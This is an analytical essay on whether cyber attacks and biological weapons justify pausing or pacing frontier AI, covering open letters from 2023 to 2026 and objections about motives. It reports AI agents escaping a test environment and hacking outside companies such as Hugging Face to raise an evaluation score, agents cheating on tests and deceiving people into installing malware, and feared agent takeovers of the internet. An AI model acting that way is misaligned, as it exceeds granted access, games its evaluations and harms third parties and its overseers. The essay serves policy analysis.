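# Cyber attacks and biological weapons as reasons to pause advanced AI: the case, the evidence and the objections

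## What a pause is and how the argument for one runs

An AI pause is a halt to training AI models above a certain size or ability, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), an essay on the debate that followed. Many supporters of a pause fear that AI systems will one day escape human control. A more practical reason for a pause is that a capable model could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and that those working to prevent such attacks need more time than the current pace of development allows.

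A company first trains a general-purpose AI model and then deploys it. In training, it runs huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. In deployment, it lets people use the result. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so only a small number of organisations can build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. This is a large part of why some people think a pause is feasible.

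### Stopping training, holding back a model, pacing

A pause acts on the first stage. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed banning the training of any general model that had more than a trillion parameters, used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or was likely to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. A model would be exempt if its developer could guarantee that it was safe. Frontier models passed these limits some time ago, so the same text adopted today would forbid far more than it did when the group wrote it. A company can also pause on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security breach by the company's own AI systems in July 2026 had forced it to pause its model training.

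A deployment hold comes later, once the model exists. Its developer keeps it from some or all users while testing it or adding safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep its dangerous abilities out of use. Governments can also cause a hold. Fortune (2026) reports that users lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year while the company complied with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of the Anthropic models. A deployment hold does not by itself stop the developer's staff from using the model or training the next one.

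Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of AI development across companies or countries, without necessarily stopping it. The word spread in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out that the statement asks for the ability to slow development and does not call for a stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), says one reason so many people could sign was that it used "pacing" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". State lawmakers used the term for something much closer to a slowdown in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that September. They called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, and to work together until progress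 on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

Some proposals combine several of these. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop training that model and similar ones, keep them from users, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The paper names this trigger as a main difference from a general moratorium, which applies whatever the tests find. A developer cannot restrict access to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it has published, because anyone can run a copy that the developer has no way to recall.

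People who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause in 2023, and Astral Codex Ten found that they could not agree on what the word meant. Some wanted a stop just before models became dangerous, lasting about as long as the leading developers' head start. Others wanted a pause that lasted until a regulator was in place, and a few wanted a total stop. Manheim argued in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that whether to stop at all depends on the details of the proposal, and that most of the discussion lacked them.

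If the case for a pause rests on hacking and biological weapons, the purpose of the extra time is probably the most important detail. Much of the 2023 debate assumed that the time would go to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Repairing vulnerable software or improving defences against disease is a different purpose, and may need a pause of a different length. Altman had something like this in mind when he said, in remarks that Axios quotes, that the industry may have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

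### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm a person does using an AI system. Loss of control is harm an AI system does by acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Loss of control became a more practical worry as companies built agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions with little human input.

Bengio and colleagues also separate the two, listing cyber attacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. They define loss of control more narrowly than the definition above does, as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities for that. The broader definition also covers smaller cases from which people can recover. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's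 agents escaped a locked testing environment and, by Axios' account, hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One of them was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The same ability can contribute to both misuse and loss of control. Skill at finding software flaws is useful to a criminal with an account, and an agent would also need it to leave its test environment. Perhaps for this reason, people often conflate the two dangers. *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* (Rai, 2026) collects technology leaders' fears about "AI misuse", but the first item is a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. That is a fear about loss of control, and tighter checks on customers would not address it because the scenario involves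 no human attacker.

### The argument in five claims

The argument for a pause on grounds of misuse needs all of the following to hold.

1. Frontier models have abilities that a cyber attack or a biological weapon calls for.
2. Those abilities give real uplift to people who would do harm.
3. Such people exist, and they would try.
4. Safeguards and other defences will not keep up.
5. A pause would lower the harm more than other measures would.

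People easily mistake a model's ability for uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other help available. Testers can show ability by asking a model expert-level questions about viruses, or by having it attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which attacks do no harm. High scores on these tests do not establish uplift. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the standard example: a model may produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it adds little if the same information is already on the internet. They ask anyone who alleges a misuse risk to describe the threat, then the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and only then the added, or marginal, risk. The direct way to measure uplift is to compare people who have the model with people who have, say,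 only a search engine. Researchers have run such studies, and the results differ by field and by the age of the model.

Even in a well-run study, a volunteer who succeeds at a laboratory task has not shown that they could build a working weapon. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to assess how much material barriers, as opposed to missing knowledge, still hold people back.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about would-be attackers in hacking, since Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In biology the evidence is thin. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and argues that a similar group with AI help could do far worse. The cult proves that such groups have existed, but not how many exist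 now or how many would choose a pathogen over an easier weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties with no particular expertise or resources, would use a bioweapon instead of bullets if he had the chance.

"Safeguards and other defences" covers two kinds of protection that fail in different ways. Safeguards apply to the model itself. Bengio and colleagues find that they have improved, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs and that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models. Other defences work whatever tool the attacker used. They include software repairs, vaccines and synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. Both kinds of protection have to keep up with new models.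 In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the pacing letter, wrote that new models arrive every couple of weeks and that work to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up". Defenders also get the new models, however, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyber security.

The last claim is a comparison with other measures, and it is the easiest to forget. Even if a danger is real and growing, a pause would be the wrong response if a deployment hold, compulsory synthesis screening or a large programme of software repair would prevent as much harm with fewer drawbacks. An advocate has to show that a pause does better than these measures, or that it adds enough on top of them to justify it.

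A critic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of the five claims. Critics who doubt the uplift, or who think almost nobody would attempt an attack, believe the danger is small, while those who reject only the comparison accept the danger but want a different remedy. The five claims are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and treats the five as independent, should give the whole argument only about 33%.

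Advocates of a pause have fair replies to this. A little help towards a terrible attack can matter more than a lot of help towards a minor one. A gap in the evidence also doesn't show that there is no danger. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about the earlier misuse studies they reviewed, where missing steps left an added risk unproven but did not show that the analysis was wrong. Waiting for proof is risky too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Misuse is also only one argument for a pause. PauseAI wants its pause to last until people know how to build advanced AI safely and keep it under democratic control, and that demand could stand even if AI gave attackers no help.

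### Two kinds of uplift

AI could let more people do what experts can already do, and it could also let experts do more harm than they could before. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes this distinction for biology, where AI might help more people obtain known pathogens or help someone develop a new and more harmful one. The distinction roughly applies to hacking too. With AI, a beginner might manage an attack that used to take a trained team, or a trained team might find previously unknown flaws and attack many more targets at once.

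Much of the public argument is about AI spreading existing skills to more people. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI could enable terrorists to carry out cyber and biological attacks that once only states could.

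A study designed to measure uplift for beginners can easily miss uplift for experts, and vice versa. If researchers find that a model helps beginners little with a routine laboratory task, they have learned almost nothing about how much it would help a specialist. The distinction also matters for policy. Helping beginners mostly raises the number of people with some chance of success, which checks on ordinary customers directly address. Helping experts raises the damage that a single success can do, and it may weaken defences built for known threats. Experts also have legitimate reasons to ask a model hard technical questions, so it is harder to refuse them without obstructing real research.

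### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Every figure in this example is invented, and none is an estimate of any real danger.

Suppose that 1,000 people each attempt an attack over a given period, and that without AI each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. If a new model raises each person's chance to 0.5%, the expected number rises to 5. If safeguards then prevent the model from helping 800 of the attackers, their chance stays at 0.1% while the other 200 have a 0.5% chance. The expected number of successes is then 0.8 + 1.0, or 1.8.

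| Invented case | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1 | 63% |
| AI help, no safeguards | 5 | 99% |
| AI help, safeguards hold four in five | 1.8 | 84% |

The last column assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. The column matters for any attack so destructive that a single success would be a catastrophe, because raising the expected number of successes from one to five mostly changes a catastrophe from quite likely to nearly certain.

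Expected harm is N × [s × p₀ + (1 − s) × p₁] × D, where N is the number of attempts, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the new model, p₁ is the chance with it, s is the share of attackers whose chance of success safeguards keep at p₀, and D is the damage per success.

If models lack the relevant ability, p₁ equals p₀ and the expected number stays at 1. The size of the uplift determines the gap between 0.1% and 0.5%. The 1,000 attempts come from the claim about how many people would try. With only ten attempts, the expected numbers fall to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.018. AI could also raise the number of attempts, if an easier job tempts more people to start. The four in five comes from the claim about safeguards. Other defences affect different parts of the formula. Repaired software lowers both p₀ and p₁, while a vaccine or a good backup lowers the damage.

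Damage per success is a separate factor that can't be inferred from the 1.8 successes, since a success could be anything from a company locked out of its files for a week to an epidemic. Uplift to experts can also raise this factor. If the model doubled the damage done by the 200 people whom safeguards missed, there would still be 1.8 successes, but the harm would rise from 1.8 units to 2.8.

The benefit of a pause depends on what would happen without it. A pause that keeps the new model from existing holds the expected number of successful attacks at 1. That is 4 fewer than if the model were released without safeguards, and 0.8 fewer than if it were released with them. The 0.8 figure is fairer if the safeguards would have been there anyway. The benefit shrinks again if older models already help attackers. If models in circulation have raised every attacker's chance of success to 0.3%, a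 pause on new training cannot undo that, and the expected number stays at 3. Releasing the new model with safeguards that limit four in five attackers to the help older models offer would raise it to 3.4, so the pause would prevent only 0.4.

The calculation also has to include what happens after the pause. In the original version, once the pause ends and the model is released, the expected number for each later period goes to 1.8 unless somebody has used the pause to prepare. Without that preparation, the pause only postpones the harm. If developers used the pause to improve their safeguards from stopping four attackers in five to stopping nineteen in twenty, the number would settle at 1.2.

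Real estimates take a similar form, but their inputs are much less certain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a simple model for turning the results of biological capability tests into estimates of risk. There is no record of how many people would attempt a biological attack, so Righetti based the inputs on historical case studies, expert judgement, and forecasts drawn from how often comparable events have happened.

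A letter's reasons for a pause therefore matter as much as its demand. If its signatories fear that people will misuse models already on sale, stopping new training would leave those models available. If they fear that agents will break out during testing, keeping a model from customers does little to prevent it. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, and one of them was a model the company had not yet released.

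## What the letters and proposals say about the two dangers

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, contains nothing about cyber attacks or biological weapons. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. They gave their reasons mostly as questions about whether to let machines spread propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and build minds that might one day outnumber and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

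The signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors to check that developers followed them. Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large computing clusters, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. None of these measures involved repairing vulnerable software or preparing for epidemics, the obvious uses of extra time for anyone worried about hackers and terrorists.

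### The follow-ups to the 2023 letter

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the signatories included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The statement mentions pandemics only to show how serious the signatories thought the danger from AI was. They did not ask for a pause. They also did not say how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign whether or not they thought an AI-designed pathogen was plausible.

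In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps*, the Future of Life Institute repeated its request for a pause on systems well beyond the current state of the art. It also recommended audits before large training runs and official approval before deployment. It used biology as a model for regulation, calling for treaties like the Biological Weapons Convention and for precautions before training like those that laboratories take with dangerous microbes. It did not argue that AI would help anyone make such microbes.

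The institute's next follow-up, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), mentions people with bad intentions. It was published that September, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that the worst people in society would turn AI into a weapon, and the psychologist Gary Marcus said that bad actors had begun to exploit it. Neither said what kind of attack he had in mind. By then the institute was asking mainly for regulation: registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences that a developer could get only by proving its system safe.

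Biological weapons appear as a reason for a pause a year after the original letter. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), writing as the head of the institute, said the risks included AI enabling terrorists to build biological and chemical weapons. He listed this with misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, and offered no evidence for it, so it is hard to tell how much weight it carried. He also called for strong cybersecurity standards to keep bad actors from misusing AI systems, but he did not claim that AI was making hackers more capable.

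### Calls for a longer stop

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal calls for a halt to training until AI is safe and under democratic control. It does not name cyber attacks or biological weapons as a reason for the halt, which PauseAI justified on broader grounds. The proposal would also forbid the deployment of any model with "dangerous capabilities", a phrase PauseAI left undefined because it expected the list of such capabilities to change as AI improved. Skill at hacking or designing pathogens would presumably be on that list, but this rule applies to deployment, not training.

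On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a bigger request. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Meghan and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

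The statement contains no reasons, but in a short introduction above it the institute lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to "national security risks" and human extinction. A crippling cyber attack or an engineered epidemic would threaten national security, so anyone who feared either could readily sign. Because the institute names neither, however, one can't count the tens of thousands of signatures as support for a pause on those grounds.

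The clearest comparison of these dangers with an AI takeover comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) name wide-scale cyber attacks and new biological weapons among the reasons a government might want to slow AI. They group these with mass unemployment, war and AI-assisted dictatorship. They think all of these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that "humanity can probably survive them". They consider AI systems taking power from humans a greater danger because nobody could reverse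 it.

This ranking is based on whether people could recover from each harm, not on how likely it is or how soon it will come. Someone who thinks an AI takeover very unlikely and an AI-assisted epidemic fairly likely could accept the ranking and still worry more about the epidemic. Scher and colleagues seem aware of such readers, since they point out that people who do not fear misaligned AI may support a halt for other reasons.

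MIRI's staff call a halt the only acceptable measure against AI takeover, but they call it an effective tool against misuse, unemployment and other harms. Other tools may be effective too, so an advocate who used hacking and biological weapons to justify decades without more capable AI would also have to show that less drastic tools would fail. MIRI's staff do not try to show this, and they don't need to, because their case rests on the risk of extinction.

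### The warnings of 2026

By 2026 the heads of AI companies were among the most prominent people warning about misuse. In January Amodei published a long essay in which he worried that AI could in effect make everyone a trained virologist and guide them through building a weapon, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He asked other companies to add safeguards like Anthropic's, and he asked governments to legislate against AI-assisted biological weapons and invest in defences such as rapid vaccine development and better protective equipment.

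The most specific request about biology came on 4 June 2026, when an open letter called on American legislators to make synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces it with all its signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The requirement would apply to companies that sell made-to-order DNA and to makers of the machines that produce it. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed, including one split into pieces that look harmless on their own. The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session.

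They wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but called the evidence on what this means for present-day security "genuinely mixed". They worried that, as models quickly improve, lack of knowledge may become much less of an obstacle to attackers. They added that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, since scientists and governments have recognised the weak point for decades.

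This caution probably explains the unusual range of people who signed, since a letter asking for a pause could hardly have attracted all of them. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis; Tristan Harris, who had also signed the 2023 pause letter; and Sayash Kapoor, the lead author of the paper that faulted earlier misuse studies for failing to show any added risk. Former national security officials, the biosecurity researchers Kevin Esvelt and Tom Inglesby, and executives of several companies that make DNA also signed.

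In the same month, Amodei made a broader proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The discovery that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and others like it posed real risks to cybersecurity had convinced him that it was time for binding regulation, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He proposed that qualified outsiders be required to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

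In the terms used here, this is a deployment hold that depends on test results. The developer could keep training during the hold. Amodei compared the system to aircraft certification. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, but he thought it too early to design them.

"Pacing the Frontier", the statement published on 28 July 2026 that made "pacing" a common word, is about AI that automates AI research and doesn't mention hacking or biology. Its signatories saw a real risk that progress would speed up until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison's blog records that Amodei cited cyber and biological attacks a few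 days before the statement, when Anthropic declined to join a letter in favour of open-weight models.

On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies. Mowshowitz reports an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's.

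The signatories wrote that society may need time to "address emerging risks" and develop security measures. The risks could include misuse. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models breaking into other companies today to a future AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it let more people sign. At least one signatory had misuse in mind. Micah Carroll, the OpenAI researcher who feared that safety work would fall behind new models, wrote that each generation made the consequences of both misuse and misalignment significantly more serious. He thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent.

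### The letter on cyber defence

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter of 27 August 2026, is the most direct of these documents about cyber attacks. It begins by warning that defenders have limited time, because AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. More than 100 companies and other organisations signed it. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security company CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard among them. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) adds Amazon Web Services.

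The signatories wanted every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency and fix its worst weaknesses first. They wanted security companies to make AI tools usable by hospitals and water utilities, governments to pay for defence where staff or money is short, and AI companies to provide model access, funding and hands-on help. They did not ask anyone to slow AI development. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter has no deadlines or binding commitments.

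If defenders have only months because models are improving, slowing the models would give them longer, so the signatories could have asked for that instead. They would probably answer that a pause by a few American companies would not stop the models "around the world" to which their first paragraph attributes the danger. They also wrote that the worldwide spread of cyber capability could be a net positive, since no single company should control the future. That view is close to the opposite of the case for a pause, although someone who wanted a pause could accept nearly everything else in the letter.

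### Two requests to slow down in September

On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked for slower AI development in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They had sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They cited recent reports of AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. If developers cannot reliably prevent this, they wrote, much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk. They did not mention biological weapons. They wanted the laboratories to create a framework for pacing development that third parties could check, and they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

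On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in June, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He listed the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and bioterrorism among the technology's serious risks, but he had changed his mind for two other reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept at once. It then calls for agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with other governments.

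Amodei said he did not want to halt training. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he briefly considered a pause agreed among governments but thought such an agreement unlikely, and in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called pausing infeasible and undesirable.

He also explained why he had thought little of the idea in 2023. He said the value of a pause depended on what people would do with the extra time, and the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn from them how dangerous ones would misbehave. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but much weaker for misuse. Governments could have spent six months in 2023 making DNA screening compulsory or repairing old software in hospitals, and neither job required studying a stronger model. The June letter said the case for screening was decades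 old.

| Date | Document and signatories | Request | Cyber or biological harm among the grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's letter; over 30,000 people | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Neither |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk; heads of three laboratories, hundreds of scientists | Make the risk a global priority | Neither; pandemics only as a comparison |
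| 2023–24 | The institute's follow-ups; the 2024 text by Aguirre | Pause, audits, licences | Biological weapons, from March 2024 |
| October 2024 | PauseAI's proposal | Stop training until it is safe and under democratic control | Neither by name |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence*; 71,390 people by July 2026 | Ban superintelligence until there is consensus on safety and public support | Neither by name; "national security risks" |
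| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, of MIRI | Halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Both, ranked below extinction |
| 4 June 2026 | DNA letter; heads of AI companies, DNA makers, scientists | Mandatory synthesis screening and records | Biological weapons |
| June 2026 | Amodei's essay on policy | Mandatory tests; power to block a release | Both |
| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier"; 1,134 AI company employees on the first day | Develop the means to slow AI later | Neither |
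| 27 August 2026 | Cyber defence letter; over 100 organisations | Money, tools and AI access for defenders | Cyber attacks |
| 3 September 2026 | Bores and colleagues; five state lawmakers | An agreed pacing framework, immediately | Cyber attacks, by AI agents |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's essay on pacing | Slower progress; outside evaluators in each company | Both listed; the slowdown rests on self-improvement and rogue agents |

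### Who does the attacking

The documents in the table that deal most directly with hacking or biological weapons call for screening, defence or tests. The five that call for a stop do so mainly for fear that people will lose control of AI. Of these five, two name biological weapons and only one names cyber attacks.

The September documents are the hardest to fit into the pattern. The lawmakers feared for digital infrastructure, and Amodei feared an attack on computers across the internet. Both cyber harms led to a request for slower development, but in each case the attacker is an AI system that nobody told to attack. The documents' recommendations seem to depend more on who causes the damage than on the type of damage. They tend to call for better defences, safeguards or tests when the attacker is a person using AI, and are more likely to call for a slowdown when it is the AI itself.

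This pattern has exceptions. MIRI's staff think a halt would help against human attackers too, and Aguirre included terrorists among his reasons for renewing the 2023 requests. Carroll feared misuse and thought a ban might become necessary. People who fear losing control of AI also do not always call for a halt. In his June essay, Amodei treats loss of control as one more thing to test for, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" only wanted the means to slow down later.

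One explanation for the pattern is that defences against human attackers are easier to picture. A terrorist who needs made-to-order DNA has to get it from somewhere, and a hacker needs a flaw that somebody could have repaired. A similar bottleneck is much harder to name for an AI system more capable than its makers, so people who fear such a system call for a halt to its development. If this explanation is right, the pattern counts against pausing AI to prevent misuse, because people who thought hard about misuse found narrower measures to ask for.

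The pattern could also come from how people write open letters. An organiser who wants a DNA law will leave out anything that might lose a signature, and a request for a pause would lose many. The absence of a pause from the DNA letter is therefore little evidence of what its signatories think of one. Two of them clearly don't see defences and slower development as competing aims. Harris signed both the DNA letter and the 2023 pause letter. Amodei signed the DNA letter and "Pacing the Frontier", and his company signed the letter on cyber defence.

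Timing may also explain some of it. The 2023 letter was about models that could do little for a hacker, so it is not surprising that it omitted cyber attacks. It is less obvious why the *Statement on Superintelligence* left them out in late 2025.

None of these documents contains a full argument for pausing training based on misuse alone. Someone who wants to make that argument has to take the danger from one group of texts and the remedy from another. They also have to show that a pause would do more good against human attackers than screening, repairs or tests would, and the documents contain little argument for that.

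### The objection about motives

Many critics distrust these warnings because of who is giving them. When Amodei and other senior figures signed "Pacing the Frontier", the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied that it was their company and "They could just stop". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports his comment and a more general suspicion that large laboratories want rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

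A company's warning that its model could threaten national security can also serve as an advertisement, because it implies that the model is very good. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement", and Observer notes that Anthropic has used its strict safety standards to set itself apart from rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing in September.

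The suspicion of commercial motives is older than these companies' recent letters. Elon Musk was among the most famous signatories of the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI training. Nevada business records show that he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. A pause would have held back OpenAI, which was then far ahead of his company.

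The strength of the objection depends on the document. The commercial interest is plain in the letter on cyber defence. AI and security companies warn of an emergency, and part of their answer is for everybody to use more AI and more security products. They advise organisations to apply frontier models to their hardest problems. But Visa and Mastercard also signed, and a wave of attacks would mostly mean losses for them. The signatories also asked AI companies to contribute significant funding, though a reader might want to see that funding materialise before giving them much credit for the request.

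In the case of the DNA letter, DNA makers face the charge of shutting out rivals. Four executives of one large maker, Twist Bioscience, signed the letter. Many of the biggest companies already screen their orders, so a law would cost them little while raising costs for competitors that do not. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, replies that several screening tools are free and open source, so a small company could comply cheaply. That answers only part of the charge, because the letter's signatories also want companies to verify customers and keep records, which adds to the cost. Still, if screening is worthwhile, it is hard to object to a rule that stops companies from gaining an advantage by skipping it.

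The heads of AI companies had little to lose by signing that letter, because the duties would fall on another industry. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of their sincerity. They also had little to gain, because a DNA law would not keep out any of their AI competitors.

A conflict of interest could do the most damage in decisions about pacing. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, each can spend less on racing the others without falling behind. Amodei presented it as a benefit that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law exists partly because such agreements can benefit the companies that make them and hurt everyone else, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, acknowledged antitrust issues. Third-party verification, which the lawmakers demanded for any agreement, would help show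 whether the companies were keeping it, but not whether its terms were fair to smaller rivals.

The usual answer to Sinofsky is that a company that stops alone will lose its place to another. The July statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and Axios describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would be better off if all slowed down but none can risk going first. This is a fair answer to the demand for a long stop. But OpenAI paused its training in the summer of 2026 after its own agents escaped, and the company survived. Sinofsky is right that companies can do more alone than their open letters suggest, at least for short periods.

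Some signatories seem to have acted against their own interests. The Next Web reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the same day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests they weren't seeking publicity and may mean they expected trouble at work. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI took a smaller risk, because their companies endorsed the statement.

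Amodei's testing proposal would also apply to his own company, and would let the government keep Anthropic's best products off the market. Anthropic already bears some costs for safety, though the details here come from Amodei, its chief executive. According to Observer, he wrote in January that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. In his November essay, he claimed that the company had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. A reputation for safety attracts customers, so the company may get some of the money back.

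Others who gave these warnings, including MIRI, the lawmakers, Kapoor and the biosecurity researchers, do not sell AI models. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 letter. None of these people is perfectly disinterested, since nonprofits need donors and politicians need attention. But a sales motive doesn't easily explain why people with no AI models to sell give the warnings too, or why some of their warnings are harsher than anything the companies have published.

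Aguirre made the reverse accusation in 2024, writing that large technology companies conceded the risks while lobbying aggressively against regulation, and that none had paused. The two accusations can both be true, because a company may welcome rules it can easily meet, oppose rules that would slow it down, and talk about danger in both cases.

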